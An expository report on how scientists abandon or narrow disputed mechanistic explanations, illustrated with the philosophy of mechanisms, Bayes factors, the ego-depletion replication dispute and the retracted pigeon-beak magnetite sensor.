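# How research communities retire disputed mechanistic explanations of empirical effects

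## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and the ways it can fail

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a regular pattern by describing the parts that produce it and what those parts do. Much of biology, psychology and neuroscience consists of such explanations, as does a growing body of work on artificial neural networks. Researchers in these fields often agree that a pattern occurs but disagree about what produces it. They keep some of the disputed explanations, narrow others, and abandon others, occasionally for bad reasons.

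In this report, an effect is a regular empirical pattern that someone wants to explain. A mechanism is the set of parts, activities and organisation that someone claims produces the effect. A research community retires an explanation when it stops using a mechanism as its working account of an effect, whether or not anyone has a replacement. Because retirement is defined by what researchers do, a community can retire a true explanation or keep a false one.

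### Parts, activities and arrows

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up to a finishing condition. One of their examples is how a nerve cell signals to its neighbour. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors, and the binding changes the voltage of the receiving cell. The molecules and receptors are entities, and diffusing and binding are activities. If one writes such a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and these activities provide most of the explanation. The explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name the activity an arrow stands for.

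The definition excludes correlations and new names for the effect, though both can pass for explanations. Crediting a powder with a "hallucinogenic virtue", for example, only redescribes what it does to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) also separates "how-possibly" accounts, which describe parts that could produce the effect, from "how-actually-enough" accounts, which describe the parts that do produce it, closely enough for the purpose at hand. Many disputes over mechanisms are about whether a how-possibly account should now count as a how-actually-enough one.

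### What makes something a working part

Many parts of a worm have nothing to do with how it moves. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a criterion, mutual manipulability, for identifying the relevant parts. A part of a system is a component of the mechanism for a behaviour if changing either the part or the behaviour changes the other. Craver offered this as a sufficient condition only, so a part that fails it may still be a component.

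Critics objected that the second half makes no sense as a causal claim, because a whole cannot causally act on its own parts, and anyone who alters the whole has already altered some of its parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich answered in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* by treating a mechanism as a process that runs from an input to an output, with the component causally between the two. Their example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. To show that a touch-sensitive neuron belongs to the mechanism, an experimenter silences it and checks whether a touch still makes the worm reverse. The experimenter then stimulates the neuron without a touch to see whether the worm reverses anyway, and finally touches the worm and records whether the neuron fires during the reversal.

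They also required that the activity the experimenter forces on the part be of the same kind as the activity that occurs naturally, and in an overlapping range of strength. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster. Extreme stimulation can kill the same neuron, but no amount of brushing will, so an experiment with extreme stimulation would show something about the neuron without showing how brushing has its effects.

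Even in this form the criterion misses some parts. A bicycle's bottom bracket, for example, holds the spindle on which the pedals turn. The bicycle can't be pedalled without it, but the bracket does not change when somebody pedals, so a recording of it would show nothing. Philosophers are still working on the question, and Baumgartner, one of the original critics of Craver's account, recently returned to it (Baumgartner and Casini 2025). It is less contentious that silencing, stimulating and recording provide different kinds of evidence in scientific disputes, and that a strong case for a component combines them.

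### The chain and where it can break

The simplest mechanistic explanation is a chain of three links. A condition X changes a component M, and M changes an outcome Y:

X → M → Y

In the worm, X is the touch, M is the firing of the neuron and Y is the reversal. As Craver and his co-authors note, X may affect Y wholly or only partly through M. Anyone who proposes such a chain makes several claims, and each can be false while the others are true. The table illustrates the possible failures with invented findings about the worm.

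| How the explanation fails | What it would look like in the worm | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Y does not follow X | Touched worms reverse no more often than untouched ones | Replicating the effect |
| M is absent, or is something else | The supposed neuron is another type of cell | Examining the component |
| Changing M leaves Y alone | Worms without the neuron reverse as before | Intervening on M |
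| M is too weak | The firing could produce only a fraction of the movement | Deriving numbers from the mechanism and comparing them with data |
| A rival predicts better | An account built on a different cell forecasts the reversals more accurately | Setting the explanations against each other |

If the effect does not replicate, there is no longer a pattern for the mechanism to explain, although M may exist and may even respond to X. Successful replications, however many, establish that Y follows X but not which mechanism connects them, because every rival mechanism for the same effect implies the same replications.

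Examining the component can be hard because it often depends on a stain, a scan or a questionnaire that identifies the component only indirectly. For example, researchers long took iron-rich cells in the pigeon's beak for the sensors of a magnetic sense, but the cells turned out to be of another kind.

Even if M is present and rises whenever X occurs, it could be a by-product rather than a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between playing violent video games and playground aggression. The games may make children aggressive, aggressive children may seek out the games, or bullying may lead to both, and the correlation is consistent with all three. Intervening on M distinguishes a cause from a by-product, but a negative result needs careful interpretation. If one of a person's two kidneys is removed,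 the other compensates, so the concentration of the blood hardly changes, even though the missing kidney had been regulating it.

Only numbers can show that a mechanism is too weak to explain an effect. In the simplest case, where influences are proportional and add up, if X raises M by *a* units and each unit of M changes Y by *b*, the route through M contributes *a* × *b*. Suppose a drug raises a hormone by 2 units, and each unit lowers blood pressure by 1.5 points. The hormone then accounts for a drop of 3 points. If the drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points, three quarters of the effect comes from something else. The verbal claims about the hormone are still true: the drug raises it, it lowers blood pressure, and blocking it would make a measurable difference.

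A mechanistic explanation can also pass all these tests while a competing explanation fits the same results, a problem philosophers call contrastive underdetermination. Researchers then have to find a condition under which the explanations imply different outcomes, because more data of the same sort will not help.

### Why one failed prediction does not settle the matter

Nobody can derive a prediction from a mechanism alone. The derivation also uses auxiliary assumptions: that the instrument works, that the procedure changes X and little else, that the subjects are of the right sort. Write T for the mechanism, A for all the auxiliary assumptions together and O for the predicted observation. The logic of a failed prediction is then:

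If T and A, then O.
Not O.
Therefore T is false, or A is false, or both are.

The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics at the start of the twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge, which is why it is called the Duhem-Quine problem. Duhem's example was an experiment by Léon Foucault. Physicists had reasoned that light should travel faster in water than in air if it consists of particles, and more slowly if it consists of waves. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem argued that this did not refute the particle theory, because the prediction also rested on assumptions about how air and water act on the particles. He thought physicists who cared enough could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result.

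Changing an assumption to save a theory can be legitimate. When the orbit of Uranus didn't fit Newton's mechanics, astronomers kept the mechanics and postulated an unseen planet, which led them to Neptune. Astronomers tried the same approach with Mercury's orbit but found no planet.

The problem is less serious in practice than in logic, because some assumptions are much safer than others. Suppose a mechanism starts with a probability of 50 per cent, the assumptions are independent of it, and the prediction comes true if and only if both hold. If the assumptions are 90 per cent certain, a failed prediction cuts the mechanism's probability to about 9 per cent. If they are only 60 per cent certain, it falls to about 29 per cent. Checking the apparatus first therefore makes a failed prediction stronger evidence against the mechanism.

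Machamer and colleagues describe a similar order of work. After a failed prediction, researchers first check whether the experiment was sound and whether the failure recurs. Then they question their beliefs about the set-up conditions. If those hold up, they look for the faulty stage of the mechanism, and they may replace that stage or abandon the whole mechanism. Biologists studying protein synthesis replaced a single activity. An early idea was that mechanical fit lined up a protein's building blocks in the right order, but biologists later attributed the ordering to weak chemical bonding.

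### Evidence that something is absent

Several of the failures in the table consist of finding no effect, or no change after an intervention. Conventional statistics is poorly suited to showing that something is absent. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, and a non-significant result means only that they would not be very surprising. There may be no difference, or the study may have been too small to detect one.

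The Bayes factor compares the two possibilities directly. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, trace it to a paper of 1935 by Harold Jeffreys. It is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another:

BF = P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₀)

Here H₁ is usually the hypothesis that there is an effect and H₀, the null hypothesis, that there is none. *Evidence against vs. in favour of a null hypothesis* points out that the fraction can be inverted, so a factor of 1/5 for the effect is a factor of 5 against it. Multiplying the odds someone gave H₁ before the study by the Bayes factor gives the odds they should give it afterwards.

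In an invented example, a mechanism implies that each animal in a maze turns left with probability 0.8, while without the mechanism the probability is 0.5. If 8 of 10 animals turn left, the Bayes factor for the mechanism is (0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9. If only 5 do, it is about 0.11, or about 9 to 1 against the mechanism.

With 6 animals out of 10, the factor is 0.43. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* follows the convention that values between 1/3 and 3 mean the data are insensitive, and the sensible response is to test more animals. Insensitive data are common. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* applied the method to published non-significant findings. Nearly two thirds of the Bayes factors indicated insensitive data, and only about a fifth of the findings supported the absence of an effect.

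To calculate a Bayes factor, somebody has to state what H₁ implies. If the mechanism in the maze had implied a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the 5 left turns out of 10 that counted heavily against it would have given a factor of 0.82, which is little evidence either way. Kass and Raftery recommend checking how far a conclusion depends on such choices. This dependence is also partly why vague mechanisms persist. If their defenders never commit to an effect size, almost no null result is strong evidence against them.

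### How disputes end

A community may drop a mechanism entirely, as is natural when the effect fails to replicate or a component of the mechanism turns out not to exist. More often, the community keeps the mechanism as the correct explanation for a narrower range of cases. For example, the scheme in which DNA makes RNA and RNA makes protein holds for nearly all organisms, but some viruses make protein directly from their RNA, and others first copy their RNA into DNA.

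The mechanism may also remain as one contributor among several, like the hormone in the blood-pressure example. Researchers usually reach this conclusion when intervening on M weakens the effect without abolishing it. The boundary with outright retirement is blurred, because defenders can call a contribution of 5 per cent a vindication and opponents can call it a defeat. It is more informative to state M's share of the effect than to use either word.

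Finally, researchers can reject a mechanism without having another to replace it. Astronomers gave up the idea that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and they had no satisfactory explanation for the anomaly until Einstein's general theory of relativity. Researchers are often reluctant to do this, and some keep an explanation despite the evidence against it because nobody has offered a better one, even though the lack of an alternative doesn't weaken that evidence.

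### Neural networks in brief

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a text or an image coded as numbers, into an output through a very large number of simple calculations. These are carried out by units arranged in layers. In the basic design, a unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training starts from random weights, compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Once the network is in use, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A language model is a network trained this way to predict the next piece of a text. Its developers know every calculation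 it performs but may still have no idea why it gives a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out from the internal calculations. Its claims fit the chain of three links well: X is a feature of the input, M is an activation or a group of them, and Y is the output. Researchers with full access to a network can record any activation and overwrite it with another value, which nobody can do with a living brain. However, the activations are unlabeled, and a claim about what one of them represents can fail in any of the ways in the table.

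## Replicating the effect: willpower as a limited resource

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that all acts of self-control draw on one limited resource. Someone who had just resisted a temptation would have less of it left and do worse on the next task. They called this drop in performance ego depletion. The idea inspired hundreds of experiments and later became a well-known example of a finding that failed to replicate. Researchers have since found an effect again under harsher conditions, but they disagree about whether it supports the original explanation.

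### Two tasks in a row

Simply Psychology's *Ego Depletion Theory* describes the best-known of the 1998 experiments. Students sat in front of chocolate and radishes, and some of them had to eat radishes and leave the chocolate alone. All the students then worked on unsolvable puzzles. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, while the others kept going for 19 to 21.

Later experiments followed the same plan. One group starts with a task that demands self-control, and the other starts with an easier version. Both groups then do the same second task, which also demands self-control. The ego-depletion effect is the amount by which the first group does worse on the second task.

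The resource was only a metaphor for some years, until Matthew Gailliot and Baumeister claimed that it had a physical basis in blood glucose, the sugar that fuels the brain. They reported that self-control lowered blood glucose and that a sugary drink restored performance. *Resource Signaling via Blood Glucose in Embodied Decision Making* reports that artificially sweetened drinks did not help, which suggested that the benefit came from the sugar's energy rather than its taste. In a 2007 review, *The Strength Model of Self-Control*, Baumeister and two co-authors called blood glucose "an important component of the energy".

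The full theory contains three claims: performance drops after people exert self-control, it drops because a limited resource has run low, and that resource is glucose. Repeating the two-task experiment tests only the first claim.

### What the published experiments could show

In 2010 Martin Hagger and his colleagues pooled the published experiments in a meta-analysis, which covered 198 tests from 83 studies, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*. The average effect size d, the difference between the two group means divided by their standard deviation, was 0.62. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.67. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.62 means the average depleted participant does worse than about 73 per cent of the control group.

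An average of published results can be badly wrong if journals mostly publish significant ones. In an experiment with 20 people in each group, the result is significant only if the observed d exceeds about 0.64. If journals published only significant results in the predicted direction, the average published d from such experiments would be above 0.64 even if the true effect were zero.

Evan Carter and Michael McCullough obtained the data behind the 2010 meta-analysis and looked for this kind of bias. One of their methods, PET, plots each study's effect against its standard error and extends the trend to an imaginary study with no sampling error. *Cognitive Reserve?* recounts that with this correction the effect disappeared and even changed sign. Another meta-analysis, in 2015, added unpublished studies and left out studies with questionable tasks. It found a reliable effect on standardised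 test scores and no effect distinguishable from zero on the other outcomes.

Small studies may show larger effects because their experimenters used more demanding procedures, in which case the PET correction would remove a real effect along with the bias. Further analysis of the old experiments could not settle whether this had happened, so researchers on both sides turned to new experiments.

### Many laboratories, one plan

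In a preregistered multi-laboratory replication, many laboratories run the same experiment, following a plan and an analysis the organisers fixed in advance. Nobody can choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data, and every laboratory's results count. The pooled sample is also large enough to detect effects that a single laboratory would miss.

Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis organised the first such test of ego depletion in 2016, with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. Participants saw words on a computer screen. The control group pressed a key whenever a word contained the letter "e", while the depletion group pressed it only if no other vowel was next to the "e". Both groups then did a second task that required self-control. Discover Magazine reported a pooled effect of d = 0.04, with a confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.15. Two laboratories found a significant effect, and a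 third found one in the opposite direction. If there were no true effect, about one of the 23 laboratories would be expected to find a significant result by chance.

Hagger and Chatzisarantis pointed out in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (2016) that all but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantive effect, so the organisers had not recruited a group of sceptics.

Junhua Dang, a psychologist who thought the 2016 task was too weak, led a second project, published in 2021, with 12 laboratories and 1,775 participants. The participants first did the Stroop task, naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They then did an antisaccade task, which requires looking away from a sudden flash. This time the effect was significant but small (d = 0.10).

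The largest test came from researchers with a stake in the theory, including Kathleen Vohs, who had developed it with Baumeister for years. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel et al., 2021), they recruited 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. They asked specialists in ego depletion to propose tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work. Independent analysts tested the main hypothesis before the lead authors saw any data.

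Each laboratory used one of two procedures. In 20 laboratories, participants crossed out every "e" on a printed page for 7 minutes. For the next 8 minutes, the control group kept crossing out every "e", while the depletion group followed a rule about neighbouring vowels. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to try to trace figures without lifting the pen, which was impossible for two of the figures, and could stop at any time. In the other 16 laboratories, participants spent 5 minutes writing a story about a trip, either freely or without the letters "a" and "n". They then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

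The effect was d = 0.06, with a confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.14. Depleted participants gave up on the tracing task about 27 seconds sooner, out of nearly 17 minutes. The gap in the radish experiment was more than 10 minutes, although the newer study's 20-minute limit may have made its gap smaller.

The preregistered rules for valid data excluded 30 per cent of the participants, far more than the team had expected. When the analysts included everyone, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. This second analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight, but it shows that the preregistered analysis only narrowly failed to find a significant effect.

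### The Bayes factor worked by hand

Vohs and her colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which readers can roughly reproduce with a pocket calculator. Under the null hypothesis H₀, the true effect is exactly 0. For the alternative H₁, the team described the true effect by a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15, as a compromise between the 0.62 of the 2010 meta-analysis and the 0.04 of the 2016 replication.

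Sampling error also makes an observed effect differ from the true one. For two equal groups with N people in total, the standard error of a small d is about 2/√N. With all 3,531 participants, it is 0.034.

Under H₀, observed effects therefore scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.034. Under H₁ they scatter around 0.30, and more widely, because the uncertainty about the true effect adds to the sampling error: √(0.034² + 0.15²) = 0.154. The Bayes factor compares the heights of these two curves at the observed value of 0.06. Apart from a constant that cancels, the height of a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation s is:

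height = (1/s) × exp(−(0.06 − m)² / 2s²)

For H₀ this gives 29.4 × 0.211 = 6.2, and for H₁ it gives 6.5 × 0.296 = 1.9, so the data are about 3.2 times as probable under the null hypothesis as under H₁.

The published factor is 4.4. Most of the difference comes from the number of participants, because the effect of 0.06 was calculated from the 2,461 people who remained after the exclusions. The standard error for that sample is 2/√2461 = 0.040, and the same calculation then gives 4.2. Rounding can account for the rest, because an effect of 0.058 would also be printed as 0.06 and gives 4.6.

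A factor of 4.4 is moderate evidence. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now give H₁ a probability of about 19 per cent. The full sample, with an effect of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.034, gives a factor of 1.3 in favour of H₁, which is practically no evidence for either hypothesis.

If the theory had predicted a small effect, say 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the confirmatory data would have favoured it by a factor of about 1.6. The experiment therefore counts against the medium-sized effect in the older literature but cannot distinguish a very small effect from none. An ordinary experiment is far too small to do so. A researcher needs about 4,900 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.08, compared with roughly 80 for a d of 0.62.

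### Were the tasks too weak?

Defenders of the theory reply that the large tests did not deplete their participants. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister argues that researchers who miss the effect have mostly failed to create the depleted state, so their results can't show what its consequences are. Defenders thus reject an auxiliary assumption of the tests, that the first task was strong enough to cause depletion.

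The 2016 replication gives this reply some support. In earlier versions of the letter task, participants first got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to suppress the habit. The 2016 version left out the first stage, and Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that participants therefore had no habit to override. Dang (2016) reanalysed the data in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* and found that the depletion group reported barely more fatigue than the control group (d = 0.07). People who had found the first task more effortful did worse on the second, but only in the depletion group.

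Baumeister takes this reanalysis to show that the replication had partly worked. However, nobody had randomly assigned people to feel more or less effort, and those who struggle with one demanding task may simply struggle with the next. Dang had found that reported effort, but not reported fatigue, predicted the size of the effect. Vohs and her colleagues found the reverse in the 2021 data. If task strength really influenced the effect, the results should be more consistent, unless one of the two ratings measures it poorly.

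Hagger and Chatzisarantis rejected the charge that their task was too easy. Participants had to hold back a quick response to each "e" to apply the rule, and the task lasted about as long as those in many experiments that had found the effect. The two sides also disagree about who chose the task. The organisers say they followed Baumeister's recommendation. He says they turned down his suggestions and that he then passed along a computerised procedure he knew nothing about.

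The 2021 tasks are harder to dismiss, because specialists in ego depletion had proposed them. The team had preregistered reported effort and difficulty as the main check on whether the first task worked, and the difference between the two groups was very large (d = 1.64). They differed much less in fatigue, averaging 3.29 and 2.89 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.24). The manipulation therefore passed its preregistered check, and anyone who says it failed has to argue that fatigue was the right measure. That argument is especially hard to make for the writing task, which participants found far more effortful than the letter task but which had almost no effect on their later performance (d = 0.01).

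In response to the last point, Englert and Bertrams doubt that guessing the number of seeds in a watermelon requires self-control, and note that the scoring rewards typical answers, whether or not they are correct. They also suspect that crossing out letters for 15 minutes bored the control group so much that it needed self-control too. These objections to the second task and the control condition are reasonable, but they do not show that the theory is right, and Englert and Bertrams take no side on whether ego depletion exists.

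Baumeister also complains that when a multi-laboratory study produced mixed results, a journal editor had the researchers feature the failure and bury the success in a supplement. His description fits the 2021 study, but that study's abstract reports the significant full-sample effect alongside the null result. Most of the detail is in the supplement, as is common for exploratory analyses.

A more general defence is that large multi-site replications tend to miss real effects. According to a column reposted as QOSHE's *Has the Strength Model of Self-Control Been Depleted?*, Baumeister and his colleagues infer this from a count of 36 such replications in social psychology up to 2022, of which only 4 had succeeded. But the same count would result if many of the original findings were false or exaggerated.

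This defence preserves the theory, but it also removes much of the evidence that made people believe it. If a few minutes of self-control are too little to deplete anyone, depletion cannot have caused the hundreds of positive results from experiments with brief tasks. Publication bias is then the obvious explanation for many of them.

### A stronger task and a larger effect

The complaint about weak tasks was testable, unlike many excuses for a null result, because it predicted that longer and harder tasks would produce the effect. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, tested this prediction on 2,078 people in 14 samples, some in laboratories and some online. Participants did a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then a Go/No-go task, which requires responding to most signals and holding back on a few. The effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35 and hardly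 varied across samples. The data were more than 700 times as probable under an effect as under none.

| Large test | Samples | Participants | First task | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | Letter task on a computer | 0.04 |
| Dang's first project, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | Stroop task | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 (2,461 after exclusions) | Letter task on paper, or restricted writing | 0.06 |
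| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 | 2,078 | Antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes | 0.31 to 0.35 |

The comparison supports the idea that strength matters, although the studies also differ in the kind of task and the outcome measured afterwards. A single experiment that randomly assigned people to 5, 15 or 40 minutes of the same task would be a cleaner test. Even so, it is no longer reasonable to claim that self-control tasks never impair later performance.

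Baumeister considers the case settled. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who has long criticised the theory and who took part in the 2021 test, finds the new result about as convincing as any in psychology. But in his essay *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he concludes that it shows only ordinary fatigue. Nobody doubted that people get tired when they work hard for a long time, but the original theory claimed that even a few minutes of self-control drain something specific to self-control.

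The new Bayes factor cannot distinguish between these views because it compares an effect with no effect. If the resource theory and a theory of ordinary fatigue both predict a d of about 0.3, the data make each of them 700 times more credible relative to the null hypothesis, and the Bayes factor between the two is 1.

To show that self-control has its own resource, researchers would have to separate self-control from other kinds of mental work. One group could do a long task that requires holding back responses, while another does a task that is just as long, hard and dull but requires no self-control. Ordinary fatigue predicts similar trouble afterwards in both groups, while the resource theory predicts more trouble in the first. The antisaccade task cannot separate these explanations by itself. According to the reposted column, Dang and his colleagues acknowledge that the task makes heavy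 demands on visual processing as well as on self-control.

Even a difference between those groups would not prove that anything had run out. Inzlicht points out that the leading theories of fatigue are about motivation, with tired people becoming less willing to make an effort they could still make. Experiments by Baumeister's own group fit this description, because depleted people's performance recovered when they were offered a good incentive. That should be impossible if the resource they need has run out. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) therefore gave up the early idea that the brain runs out of fuel. In the revised theory, people cut back on effort to conserve what they have left.

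Conservation fits the incentive results, but it makes the theory much harder to distinguish from a motivational one, since both now predict that people hold back and that a reward can change their minds. The one remaining difference is that people who draw on a reserve should be especially depleted afterwards, and Baumeister reports this in people who make the extra effort. That finding predates the large replications and would be a good candidate for one.

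The motivational account has problems too. In the 2021 test, the depletion group reported as much motivation for the second task as the control group, with a Bayes factor of about 34 in favour of no difference. Performance barely differed either, so there was little for a loss of motivation to explain. Whether the account holds for longer tasks remains open.

### What became of glucose

The glucose claim was the most specific part of the theory and has fared worst. A rough estimate shows one reason. An adult brain uses about 20 watts, or 6,000 joules in five minutes. If a difficult task raised that by 5 per cent, the extra 300 joules would require about 0.02 grams of glucose. A healthy adult's blood contains about 5 grams, which the liver keeps replenishing, so five minutes of self-control would use less than half a per cent of the glucose in circulation.

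This calculation does not rule out a local shortage of glucose. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* cites direct measurements in the brain as evidence that the brain's glucose supply can limit performance on demanding tasks. But the limit applies to demanding thought in general, and the paper finds no support for the idea that self-control uses an unusual amount of glucose. If that is right, glucose cannot be the resource specific to self-control that the original theory proposed.

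In a 2016 paper, *The Bitter Truth About Sugar and Willpower*, Vadillo, Gold and Osman found that the glucose experiments themselves also provided weak evidence and showed signs of selective reporting. They used p-curve analysis, which examines only the significant results. When an effect is real, most of these results have p-values well below the usual threshold of 0.05, whereas without an effect the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05.

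Ulrich Schimmack had reached a similar conclusion in 2012 by asking whether the original glucose papers reported too many successes. If each of ten experiments has a 50 per cent chance of a significant result, the chance that all ten succeed is about one in a thousand. Gailliot's small studies had succeeded almost every time. In *The Power of Post-Hoc Power*, a post on his blog Replication Index, Schimmack adds that Baumeister acknowledged during peer review that the published studies came from a larger set with many null results, and defended this as normal practice at the time.

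Baumeister and his co-authors later conceded that the reported fall in blood glucose had not replicated consistently, though they still believed that consuming glucose counteracts depletion. The move from exhaustion to conservation made the glucose claim somewhat harder to refute. If the body conserves glucose, blood glucose need not fall, so a failure to find a fall is no longer evidence against the theory. Defenders would then need another measurement to show that the body is conserving glucose in particular.

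Schimmack declares the glucose theory dead and writes that Baumeister effectively concedes this in his own 2024 review. The abstract of that review, *Self-control and limited willpower*, contains no such concession. In it, Baumeister and his colleagues list the link to "physical bodily energy (glucose)" among the ways researchers have developed the theory, along with the new emphasis on conservation. They also describe the replicability of ego depletion as well established. The glucose explanation has lost ground elsewhere. *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* (2025) describes it as something researchers once thought and meta-analyses have since cast into doubt.

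## Checking that the supposed component is what it was taken for

Nobody disputes that glucose exists or that the brain burns it. Researchers searching for the pigeon's magnetic sense, by contrast, relied for nine years on a component that turned out to be a different kind of cell than they had thought.

The effect here, animals' ability to sense magnetic fields, is much better established than ego depletion. In 1965 Friedrich Merkel and his doctoral student Wolfgang Wiltschko altered the magnetic field around captive European robins that were restless to migrate, and the birds changed the direction they tried to go. *Myths in magnetosensation* (Nimpf and Keays, 2022) calls this the first compelling experimental evidence of a magnetic sense. Researchers have since found one in many other animals, including newts, lobsters, bats and honey bees.

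The sensor has been much harder to find. Magnetic fields pass freely through living tissue, so the sensor could be anywhere in the body. The Earth's field is also weak, at about 50 microtesla, roughly a hundredth of the field at the surface of a fridge magnet.

### Six patches in the beak

In 2003 Gerta and Günther Fleissner of Goethe University Frankfurt and their colleagues proposed that pigeons have a sensor in the upper beak. They stained slices of its skin with Prussian blue, which turns iron deposits blue. Iron-rich cells appeared in six patches at fixed places on the two sides of the beak. Each cell contained 10 to 15 dark blue beads, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and a larger oval structure that did not stain.

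The Frankfurt group took the cells for endings of the ophthalmic nerve, a branch of the trigeminal nerve that carries sensation from the beak to the brain. They took the beads for clusters of magnetite, a strongly magnetic iron oxide. In this type of sensor, the Earth's magnetic field pulls on the magnetite, the pull opens channels in the cell membrane, and the nerve fires.

Earlier findings had made such a sensor plausible. Some bacteria swim along magnetic field lines using chains of magnetite crystals, so living cells can build a magnetite compass. According to *The magnetite-based receptors in the beak of birds*, researchers found magnetic material in pigeons' heads in 1979 and later found iron-rich structures near the ophthalmic nerve. Support grew from 2004, when researchers reported that cutting the ophthalmic nerve impaired pigeons' ability to learn from magnetic signals. *Magnetoreception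 in birds* reports that numbing the skin of the beak suppressed the effect that a strong magnetic pulse otherwise has on birds. Falkenberg, Fleissner and colleagues (2010), in *Avian Magnetoreception*, reported similar nerve endings in garden warblers, robins and chickens.

Most of this evidence concerned the nerve or the beak as a whole, so it suggested that something in the region mattered to the magnetic sense but could not show that the blue cells were nerve endings. That identification came from the microscope work, and because the Fleissners also took part in the 2010 study, that study could easily have repeated a mistake. The neuroscientist David Keays recalled in Science News' *Pigeon navigation finding called off-course* that "everybody believed it," and at first he did too.

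### Nerve cells or immune cells?

Keays, then in Vienna, wanted to know which compounds the sensor contained. With Christoph Treiber and other colleagues, he examined about 250,000 thin slices of tissue from the beaks of more than 200 pigeons. Iron-rich cells were easy to find, but their locations and numbers varied widely. One pigeon had 108,000 of them, and another of the same age and sex had about 200. Similar birds should have similar numbers of sensory cells, so this counted against a sense organ with a fixed layout, though it did not yet show what the cells were.

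One pigeon with an infected beak had tens of thousands of iron-rich cells at the site of the infection. Immune cells gather at infections, and one type, the macrophage, engulfs worn-out red blood cells and stores their iron. A single sick bird could not rule anything out, but the team now had a rival identification to test, that the iron-rich cells were macrophages.

They tested it with antibodies that bind to molecules typical of one kind of cell. Nimpf and Keays report that fewer than 0.1 per cent of more than 2,500 iron-rich cells had nerve-cell markers, whereas about 95 per cent had immune-cell markers. These results ruled out the claim that the iron-rich cells were generally nerve cells. Another dye showed that the unstained oval structure was a cell nucleus. This is also hard to reconcile with the 2003 account, because the nucleus of a sensory nerve cell is in the cell body, far from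 the cell's endings in the skin.

The iron was also of an unexpected kind. Under the electron microscope, the cells were full of structures resembling ferritin, the protein in which animals store iron. *Magnetic navigation putting cat among pigeons*, a statement from the University of Western Australia, where some of the team worked, identifies the iron as mainly ferrihydrite, an ordinary storage form, so the beads could not have been mainly magnetite. The team also found similar cells in feather follicles and elsewhere in the skin, so they were not confined to the six patches.

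### Could the team have overlooked the nerve cells?

The Fleissners replied that "not having found the structures … does not mean that they do not exist". They said that they had never claimed nerve endings were the only iron-rich cells in the beak, and that the Vienna team had obviously overlooked the endings because they were so hard to find.

The percentages leave some room for nerve cells among the iron-rich cells. If 0.1 per cent were nerve cells, the pigeon with 108,000 iron-rich cells would have had about a hundred. But the pigeon with 200 would probably have had none, so such cells could hardly form a sense organ common to all pigeons. The Vienna team's macrophages also closely resembled the cell in a photograph the Frankfurt group had published, with the same beads and oval. An unknown sensor might still exist nearby, but it would not be the structure the Frankfurt group had described.

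A later test of the stain partly supported the reply. Curdt, Haase and colleagues (2022), in *Prussian blue technique is prone to yield false negative results*, applied Prussian blue to bacteria that contain chains of magnetite, and the chains did not stain. The Frankfurt and Vienna teams would therefore probably both have missed a sensor built like the bacterial one. But this does not support the 2003 claim, which was about structures that did turn blue. The Frankfurt group thought it had found dense clusters of much smaller iron oxide crystals, which the stain can detect.

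Curdt and colleagues also doubted whether the nerve-cell markers in the earlier studies pick out the finest nerve endings, so they labelled the endings of the ophthalmic nerve in blackcaps with a tracer and looked for iron-rich cells nearby. They found none there, and they did not find the six patches either, although they mapped the distribution of iron-rich cells in only two birds. Michael Winklhofer co-wrote both this paper and the 2003 one. Henrik Mouritsen, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, had changed his mind much earlier. After looking at several hundred of the Vienna samples, he told Science News in 2012 that Keays's laboratory was very probably right.

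### Retirement without a successor

The Vienna team had no other sensor to propose. "Today we've been able to remove those pieces that just didn't fit," Keays said in his institute's statement, *Magnetic navigation putting the cat among the pigeons* (IMP).

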